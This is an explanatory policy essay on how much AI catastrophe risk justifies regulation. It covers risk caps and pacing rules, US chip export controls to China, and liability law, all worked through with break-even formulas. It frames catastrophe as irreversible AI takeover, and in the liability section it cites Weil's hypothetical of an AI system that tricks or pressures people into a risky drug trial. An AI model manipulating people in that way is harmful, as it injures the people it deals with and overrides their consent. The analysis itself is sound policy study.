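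The AI Futures Project got its 1% from an example. In it, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation could cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. However, the regulation is meant to lengthen this period. If the period lasted 30 months, the average monthly risk per company would have to be below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

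The AI Futures Project calls its own limit of 1% a month "enormously high". It compares this with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The project's limit works out to about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. Other industries are also far stricter. American bridge codes set a target of about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over 75 years, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death.

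These comparisons show how dangerous the AI Futures Project thinks the situation is, not how much danger it would like to tolerate. It suggested setting the cap at whatever level the United States could achieve alone. Aviation regulators can demand a risk of one in a billion because engineers know how to build aircraft that safe. If nobody can build advanced AI that is comparably safe, applying the aviation standard would halt its development, which people who want a halt would consider the right outcome.

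A cap also requires someone to measure the risk, and experience is of little help in doing so. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, there would still be a 70% chance of a year without one. At a tenth of that risk, the chance would be 96%, so one safe year barely distinguishes the two levels of risk. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing assessment of AI companies by METR, an outside evaluation group, doesn't include an estimate of the probability.

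By November, members of the group had turned against starting with this approach. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve such models anyway, which companies could use to justify continuing. Westover would start with cruder rules, such as a six-month lag, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

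### Can a cap and a deadline both hold?

A government that caps risk may also want to promise that the slowdown won't let a rival overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked when a government can keep both promises.

In his model, the hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of operating the current model, which lasts as long as the model is in use. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, where *v* is the speed of progress and *k* is the danger per unit of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both dangers, for the current model and all later ones.

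If *S* stays at zero, slowing down makes things worse. The same advances still have to happen, so the total danger from advancing is unchanged, but people spend longer exposed to each model. A slowdown helps only if it produces enough knowledge to outweigh this extra exposure.

Gan gave the regulator a deadline of 12 months, meaning that no level of capability may arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed. This is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. The cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. Whether both promises can hold then follows in four steps:

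1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month just by operating, enough for a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the cap, so the hazard has to halve almost six times.
2. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30.
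4. The 17.2 months fit into 30 only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed. Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

The fourth step gives a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore looked for a policy that works. Under "learn-then-replay", companies spend the first year only on safety research and then develop AI along the same path as before, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research can proceed at its original speed with an eighth of the computing power instead of half. If the rest goes to safety research, the policy fulfills both promises as long as that research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan could neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

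| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year value of AI services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% of Gan's assumption | 75% | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, with 7.5 months of learning | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

Under this policy, customers get no AI services for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% because services are worth far more after the most advanced AI arrives. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate throughout. Companies with no revenue for that long could hardly keep buying chips that fast, and the policy relies on those chips to catch up. The version with the smallest loss, which leaves customers with about 39% of computing power after the learning phase, seems more realistic.

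Gan doesn't combine risk and lost services into one figure, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a catastrophe would end all AI services, only those services count, and the policy removes the same share of the risk whatever its starting level. Giving up 13% of services then breaks even if the risk at full speed is about 14%, and giving up 4.1% breaks even at about 4%. Losing control of AI would do much more harm than ending its services, so someone who counts that harm should accept the same loss of services at lower probabilities of catastrophe.

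The baseline probability also determines whether a cap slows anyone down. In Gan's scenario, companies going at full speed would exceed the cap from month 13 onward. If the full-speed risk were below about 5.5% instead of 75%, the same scaling suggests that companies would never reach the cap. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%, so many of those researchers should expect this cap to do little. They might still oppose it because they expect the assessors to overestimate the risk.

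### The productivity of safety research

Gan's main unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured it, so he inferred it from the AI Futures Project's example. He treated the regulation in that example as a one-year pause at the start and chose the research productivity that would make such a pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

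The 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the number of companies and the one-year deadline are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which it offered "for the sake of example". Gan chose other inputs, such as how computing power is divided at full speed, as illustrations. The 8% in his results therefore depends on the group's judgment of how much difference a year makes and is not evidence for that judgment.

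If research is less productive than assumed, a cap that makes companies slow down until they are safe enough causes a longer delay. In Gan's simulation, the delay relative to full speed is 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Either is long enough for the rival to catch up, which takes 12 months. A fixed limit on computing power causes the same delay however productive research is, but leaves people less safe if research is less productive.

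In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, the AI Futures Project's second option, adjusted to use the full year, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A lag raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power accumulates during the pause and companies later move through the dangerous stage faster, which reduces their exposure. This result depends on the assumption that going twice as fast only doubles the danger of advancing. If it more than doubles the danger, the benefit could disappear.

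It is also uncertain whether lessons from today's models will apply to stronger ones. If they do, Gan finds that a year-long pause works best at the start. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete along the way and stronger models make research three times as productive, the best time is about nine months into the 18-month period. Bostrom's timing model, described earlier, also favors a late pause. The AI Futures Project agrees that time is more valuable later, and sees it as a drawback that limits on computing power add most of their time early.

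More safety research doesn't necessarily require slower development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests a rule that takes computing power for safety research from customers and leaves capability research alone. This cuts a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. Someone who trusts this result could support a large shift toward safety and still oppose pacing, though the result is less encouraging for anyone who thinks a 51% risk is far too high.

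### Where Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree

Both want to slow AI down, but they expect very different things from a slowdown.

| Question | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| How much would a year help? | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | In its example, about a year cuts the risk from 75% to 40% |
| How low can the risk go? | "Very small", with the right choices | Very small only after many years of slowdown |
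| Is action by the United States enough? | Domestic law comes first, with some coordination with China | Probably not |
| How far ahead is the United States? | Rarely more than 6–12 months | 4–8 months, or about a year if it halted and China had to catch up |
| Should development stop? | No, a pause is infeasible and undesirable | Yes, as soon as possible, while trying to negotiate with China |

The figure for the American lead in Amodei's column comes from a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It is close to the AI Futures Project's figure, so the lead can't explain much of the disagreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks both figures miss the main American advantage, which is about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly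 determines how fast research goes, so a country with more of it can afford to slow down for a while. (This assumes that export controls on chips keep working.)

They may also mostly agree on how much a year of slowdown would reduce the risk. One reader of StanislavKrym's post says Amodei has repeatedly put the risk of doom at 15–25%. Suppose a year of slowdown removes the same share of the risk for everyone as in the AI Futures Project's example.

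| Risk at full speed | After one extra year | After two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 75% | 40% | 17% |

Someone who starts at 20% could reasonably say that a year or two greatly reduces the risk and that a halt is unnecessary. For someone who starts at 75%, two years still leave a 17% risk, and two years is longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China looks essential. The difference in starting probability alone could produce most of the disagreement about policy, even if both sides agreed completely about safety research.

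Lifland admits that Amodei never says domestic action would be enough, but infers that he thinks so from how little he writes about international coordination in his second essay. But global coordination is one of the three steps in Amodei's first essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk very small but doesn't argue for it. The missing argument matters because this claim is what separates Amodei's position from the case for a halt.

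### Why Anthropic doesn't go further alone

Häggström objects that Amodei wants everyone to wait 60–90 days but will adopt only a 14-day wait unless competitors are guaranteed to follow. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This puts him among the supporters of "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

The reader who reported Amodei's estimates defends him by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone doubles the risk of it going badly from about 20% to 40%.

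That leaves out the second half of SURA. Suppose that Anthropic's decision to stop might persuade everyone else to slow down, which would cut the risk to 5%. Stopping and continuing would then carry equal risk if the chance of persuading them was 57%. If Anthropic's leadership made no difference to safety, any chance of persuading them would make stopping the safer choice. So the argument depends less on how dangerous AI is than on how much safer Anthropic's leadership makes it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

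### Skeptics of pacing

Some people oppose slowing AI development because they want superintelligence and a slowdown might prevent it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. In this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk, because without superintelligence everyone now alive would eventually die.

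Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11%. The risk of permanence is a weaker objection to mild rules. A company that waits 60 days to use a new model in its own research can still sell the model, so it keeps earning revenue and attracting investment.

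Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Endorsing the goal is much easier than defending any particular mechanism, and if nobody works out a good one in advance, politicians may adopt a bad one in a crisis. We can infer almost nothing about a person's estimate of the risk from their support for "pacing" in general, because a 14-day wait and a six-month lag have very different break-even probabilities.

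Fist and Khan call slowing AI a drastic step, given AI's potential benefits. They would prepare for it now with measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, such as requiring more openness about automated research. They are cautious partly because the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is unclear. They note that, as of August 2026, an independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration. The evidence has since strengthened. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

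Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that the main disagreement is about speed. Many people who aren't very worried also expect human-level AI soon, but they think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, society will have time to react without a special rule.

The two camps could still agree on some rules. The AI Futures Project points out that a ban on using recent models for AI research slows progress most when AI is rapidly improving itself. People who doubt that this will happen should expect the ban to slow progress very little.

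## Export controls on AI chips

How much the United States can slow its own AI companies without falling behind China depends partly on the size of its lead. Since 2022, the US government has tried to preserve that lead by restricting sales to China of the chips that train and run advanced AI. The controls reduce American companies' revenue and give China another reason to build its own chip industry. They are worthwhile if AI becomes powerful enough to give a country a decisive economic or military advantage while China still depends on foreign chips. The break-even probability here therefore applies to AI reaching that point in time, not to a catastrophe.

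### From the 2022 controls to the remote-access rule

The current campaign began in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to stop China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. These tools print the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the explicit focus on AI to October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted both AI chips and the tools for making them. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and in January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

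President Trump then loosened the controls. A deal with China in June 2025 allowed licensed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. In December 2025, Trump said he would license sales of the more powerful H200, and the government began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The first H200s reached China in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

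The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent, in other countries, chips that they could not buy at home. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which at half speed would take about ten months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

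### A bet on timing

Let *q* be the probability that decisive AI capabilities arrive while the controls still bind, meaning before Chinese chips catch up. Three other quantities matter:

- *R*, the revenue that American companies lose in either case;
- *D*, the harm from speeding up China's own chip industry, if the capabilities come later;
- *V*, the value of the advantage that the controls secure, if the capabilities come in time.

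The controls gain *V* with probability *q* and lose *D* with probability 1 − *q*, and they always cost *R*. They break even when *q* × *V* = *R* + (1 − *q*) × *D*, which gives

q\* = (*R* + *D*) / (*V* + *D*)

This has the same form as the doctors' treatment threshold.

Suppose *R* is $50 billion, *D* is $200 billion and *V* is $2 trillion. The controls are then worthwhile if *q* is above 11%. These dollar figures are illustrative, and the table varies them one at a time.

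| Change to the illustration | Break-even value of *q* |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| No lost revenue | 9% |
| No harm from speeding up China's industry | 2.5% |
| That harm is $1 trillion | 35% |
| Advantage worth $10 trillion | 2.5% |
| Advantage worth $400 billion | 42% |
| Advantage worth $50 billion | 100% |

Lost revenue hardly affects the result, though it gets much of the attention in public arguments. Nvidia's recent licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion a quarter, so $50 billion is about five years of sales at that rate. Unrestricted sales would probably be larger. The other two inputs affect the result far more, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

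*V* also includes an implicit assumption about how effective the controls are. It is only the part of the advantage of having the best AI that China would have matched if it could have bought the chips, because the United States might have the best AI anyway. If the whole advantage is worth $2 trillion and the controls are responsible for a fifth of it, *V* is $400 billion and the threshold is 42%.

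### The ICLE comparison

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes two visions of when transformative AI will arrive, without choosing between them. In the first, it arrives within two or three years, and denying China chips limits how much advanced AI China can run, even if it copies the models. Amodei, who supports the controls, expected very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. In the second, transformative AI takes ten years or more, so China has time to develop its own chips, and the controls mainly deprive American companies of revenue and push China toward self-sufficiency. The technology analyst Ben Thompson is among those who worry about this outcome.

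The two visions are useful, but a forecast spreads probability over many dates. Suppose a skeptic gives decisive AI a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, with the same chance each year until it arrives. That implies a 37% chance within ten years. If Chinese chips need ten years to catch up, the skeptic should support the controls under the illustrative numbers. The skeptic should oppose them only if China can catch up in less than about two and a half years. A long timeline alone is therefore a weak reason to oppose the controls. Opponents also need to believe that China will catch up quickly, that the backlash will be severe, or that the advantage is small.

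ICLE also describes a cost that could apply on either timeline. China has a reason not to attack Taiwan while it depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes the world's most advanced chips. Cutting China off from those chips weakens that reason, while the American economy still depends on them. If the controls raise the chance of a $10 trillion war by two percentage points, they add $200 billion to the expected cost on both timelines and raise the threshold from 11% to 20%.

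### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 27 January 2026) offers a more detailed way to "make hidden assumptions explicit". Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government. They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop improving for a long time? Is it easy or hard to catch up with someone else's breakthrough? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and copying what exists?

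Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them; seek mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect models, chips and talent; use the lead to develop AI at a safer pace |
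| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks; use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defenses or block others; invest in robotics |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Spread AI through the economy and military; keep chip controls without hindering sales to other countries |
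| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; keep critical parts of the industry at home |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps as open source; expect little from chip controls, which may even backfire |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; make American and allied systems the default |

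Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls by name in only the four worlds where China is racing. They support them strongly in World One and moderately in World Five, and have doubts about them in Worlds Three and Seven. The two pairs differ in how hard it is to catch up, not in whether superintelligence is possible. In the break-even formula, easy copying lowers *V*, because an advantage that a rival can soon match isn't worth much.

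They advise officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds where a mistake would be most dangerous. The hedging is essential because even if an official thinks World Seven is the most likely and gives World One only a 15% chance, that 15% would be enough to justify the controls on the illustrative numbers, provided superintelligence came in time.

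The framework omits that proviso. It covers whether AI will reach superintelligence but not when, so superintelligence that arrived in 2050 would still count as World One. By then China might have excellent chips of its own. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that a Chinese alternative would make chip controls almost useless in World Three, but the same would be true in World One after enough time.

### The plateau argument and the evidence from 2026

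Sullivan had called the H200 decision "nuts", but Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (26 February 2026) used his framework to defend it. It argued that the strictest controls made sense if superintelligence was just a few years away and required chips that only America had, but that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. The paper predicted that future gains would come from useful applications, so controls would only shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

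Even if AI had reached a plateau, that alone would not have supported this conclusion under the framework. Sullivan and Feldman still want chip controls in World Five, where AI is bounded but catching up is hard. To argue for World Seven, one must also show that catching up is easy. Brookings offers evidence that it is. The Chinese company Zhipu had built its GLM-5 model entirely with Chinese chips, and the model's coding ability was similar to that of American tools. But Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between China and the United States may be widening, as GovConWire reported.

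Evidence since February has gone against the claim about a plateau. METR measures AI progress by the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, the horizon would have grown more than fivefold in the nine months after the Brookings article.

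Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, are similar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the test's environments, while the best models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

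Neither result proves that superintelligence is near. AI improves fastest at software tasks and puzzles with checkable answers, and good test scores alone wouldn't give a country a decisive advantage. Still, anyone who accepted the plateau argument should now raise their estimate of *q*. Suppose somebody thought in February that *q* was 5%, and that results like these are three times as likely if decisive AI is coming in time as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 14%, above the illustrative threshold. Somebody who started at 1% would reach only 3% and could still oppose the controls.

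Some people who follow AI closely have updated in this direction. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote on 1 December that recent evidence suggests shorter timelines, but they already wanted American companies to slow down, so they did not change sides. Brookings's argument for looser controls is conditional on superintelligence being distant, so it gets weaker as that becomes less likely.

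### Why the government changed course in November

The government changed its position, from licensing H200s in January to restricting remote access in November. This looks like what the framework would recommend after a year of rapid progress. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. Johnson also connects the rule with growing concern about AI's usefulness for hacking and designing biological weapons.

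But reporters describe several other causes. A few days before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China.

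In an unusual sign of this dispute, the press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers the controls, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. The idea also predated the scandal, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access on 12 January (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

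The timing of the earlier loosening also counts against AI progress as the main cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of BIS pressed his staff during 2026 to approve H200 sales faster. Evidence of rapid AI progress was accumulating in those same months, so officials acting on a rising estimate of *q* should have been slowing the approvals.

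Congress seems to have moved for similar reasons. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defense bill. One would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of such measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

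### How far the controls have set China back

Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without the controls, so every estimate of the delay is indirect. The clearest effect is on hardware. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would then probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC. The US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would make just 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

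The gap between American and Chinese chips appears to be growing. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites another analysis, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In a comparison by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If these figures are even roughly right, Chinese chips won't catch up for years. This raises *q* by giving AI more time to arrive while the controls still bind.

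China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they might limit how many people can use those models. For example, DeepSeek had to restrict access after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked computing power. Anthropic puts the American lead in models at several months or more. It thinks stricter controls, together with action to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months.

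News reports in 2026 differed on whether Chinese AI models were catching up with US models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap in July. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

None of these figures measures the delay that the controls have caused. American companies also have far more capital, which Chan's testimony to Congress lists among the reasons for the difference in computing power, so part of the lead would exist even if China could buy every chip it wanted. But part of China's ability comes from America, through smuggled chips and distillation, so tilmanr and Schaeffer separate "homegrown" capabilities from "US-derived" ones. Someone who thinks most of China's progress is derived from American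 models could believe that the controls have achieved little so far and would achieve much more if the government prevented smuggling and distillation.

### The case that the controls backfire

One argument critics make is that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more inventive. ICLE describes how DeepSeek reprogrammed part of each chip it could legally buy to get around limits on how fast the chips could exchange data. Chan points to Chinese models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run them. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it, and that discovering them takes a lot of computing power. ICLE adds that engineers who are busy saving computation can't work on something else.

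The other argument is about *D*. The Cipher Brief reports that the controls have greatly accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and that Huawei's founder says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward it. If this is right, it weakens the case for the controls in two ways. A larger *D* raises the break-even probability, and faster progress by Chinese chipmakers lowers *q* because the controls stop binding sooner. In the illustration, raising *D* to $1 trillion and shortening China's catch-up time from ten years to five would turn the skeptic with the 15-year forecast against the controls, because that person's *q* would fall from 37% to 21% while the break-even probability would rise to 35%.

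The size of *D* depends on how much of China's effort the controls caused. Anthropic notes that the Chinese government launched its major chip programs years before the controls, and argues that they still haven't produced a serious competitor. (Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, just as Nvidia has one in selling chips.) China's response to the H200 also supports the view that the controls caused little of the effort. When the US offered the chips, China attached conditions to protect its push for self-reliance. James reported that Chinese chips already dominated the market by the time the first H200s arrived. If China would build its own industry under any American policy, the controls add little to *D*, and the break-even probability is closer to 2.5% than 11%.

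The choice of which exports to restrict also matters. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) would control chipmaking tools more and chips less, because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Thompson holds a similar view. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but a ban on tools makes it harder for them to supply that market. Tool controls could therefore slow China's industry even if decisive AI comes late, which would make *D* negative. If that benefit exceeded the lost revenue, tool controls would be worthwhile at any value of *q*.

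So far the evidence favors tool controls, since SMIC's lack of EUV machines explains much of China's weakness in hardware. The controls have not stopped Chinese progress completely, as SMIC was selling fairly advanced chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines, but they have kept its output of those chips to a small fraction of what it planned. Tool controls also depend on allies whose companies lose sales. ASML, for example, made 29% of its sales in China in 2023.

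## Liability for AI harms

A government can also let AI developers make their own decisions and then make them pay for the harm they cause. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants this to be the main way of governing advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that regulators don't know which precautions would make the most advanced systems safe, but that companies would have a reason to find out if they expected to pay for accidents. (Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than broken contracts.)

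Liability rules require someone to estimate how likely a harm is, but they differ in who does so and when. In this section, "catastrophe" means a harm too large for the responsible company and its insurers to pay for.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. The owner should take a precaution if

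*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the January days were short and the wartime harbor was busy.

This is the break-even formula without a term for effectiveness, so for a precaution that removes only part of the danger, *P* should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and would cut the chance that a model causes $1 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. The test would prevent $10 million of damage on average, so a developer who skips it is negligent.

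A court applying a negligence rule estimates the probability of harm after the accident, though it has to ask what a reasonable developer would have believed beforehand. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court has to decide only who caused the harm and how large it was. The developer estimates the probability in advance, when it decides how much to spend on safety and whether to release the model.

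Weil prefers strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, not whether it should have released the model. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the victim can't name a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

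American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Gabriel Weil thinks they could treat the development of advanced AI the same way. But in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said courts were unlikely to do so unless someone persuaded them that AI was that dangerous.

### When a company can't pay

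Both rules fail when the loss, *L*, is larger than the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company able to pay at most *A* treats every larger loss as if it were equal to *A*. If the loss has probability *p*, the company's expected cost is *p* × *A* instead of *p* × *L*, so it takes too few precautions and does too many dangerous things.

For example, a $50 million precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile for society if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 20,000. For a developer that can pay at most $10 billion in damages, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by at least 1 in 200. The developer also gains nothing from a measure that would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $20 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

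The $10 billion figure is realistic. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to reach their limit at about that amount, which is the value of 1,000 statistical lives. Nobody could bring a liability claim if AI killed everyone.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose the developer in the earlier example can pay at most $400 million. Under strict liability, the $5 million test lowers its expected payment by only $4 million, from $8 million to $4 million, so it skips the test. Under negligence, running the test frees it from liability and saves the full $8 million, so it runs the test. If it could pay less than $250 million, it would skip the test under either rule. Negligence has this advantage only when a court can say which precaution the developer should have taken, and Weil doubts that courts can do this for advanced AI.

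### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when their systems cause smaller harms. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for their own harm.

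For the developer to bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe, the award also has to allow for the chance that no near miss ever happens:

award = (*p* × *L*) / *q*

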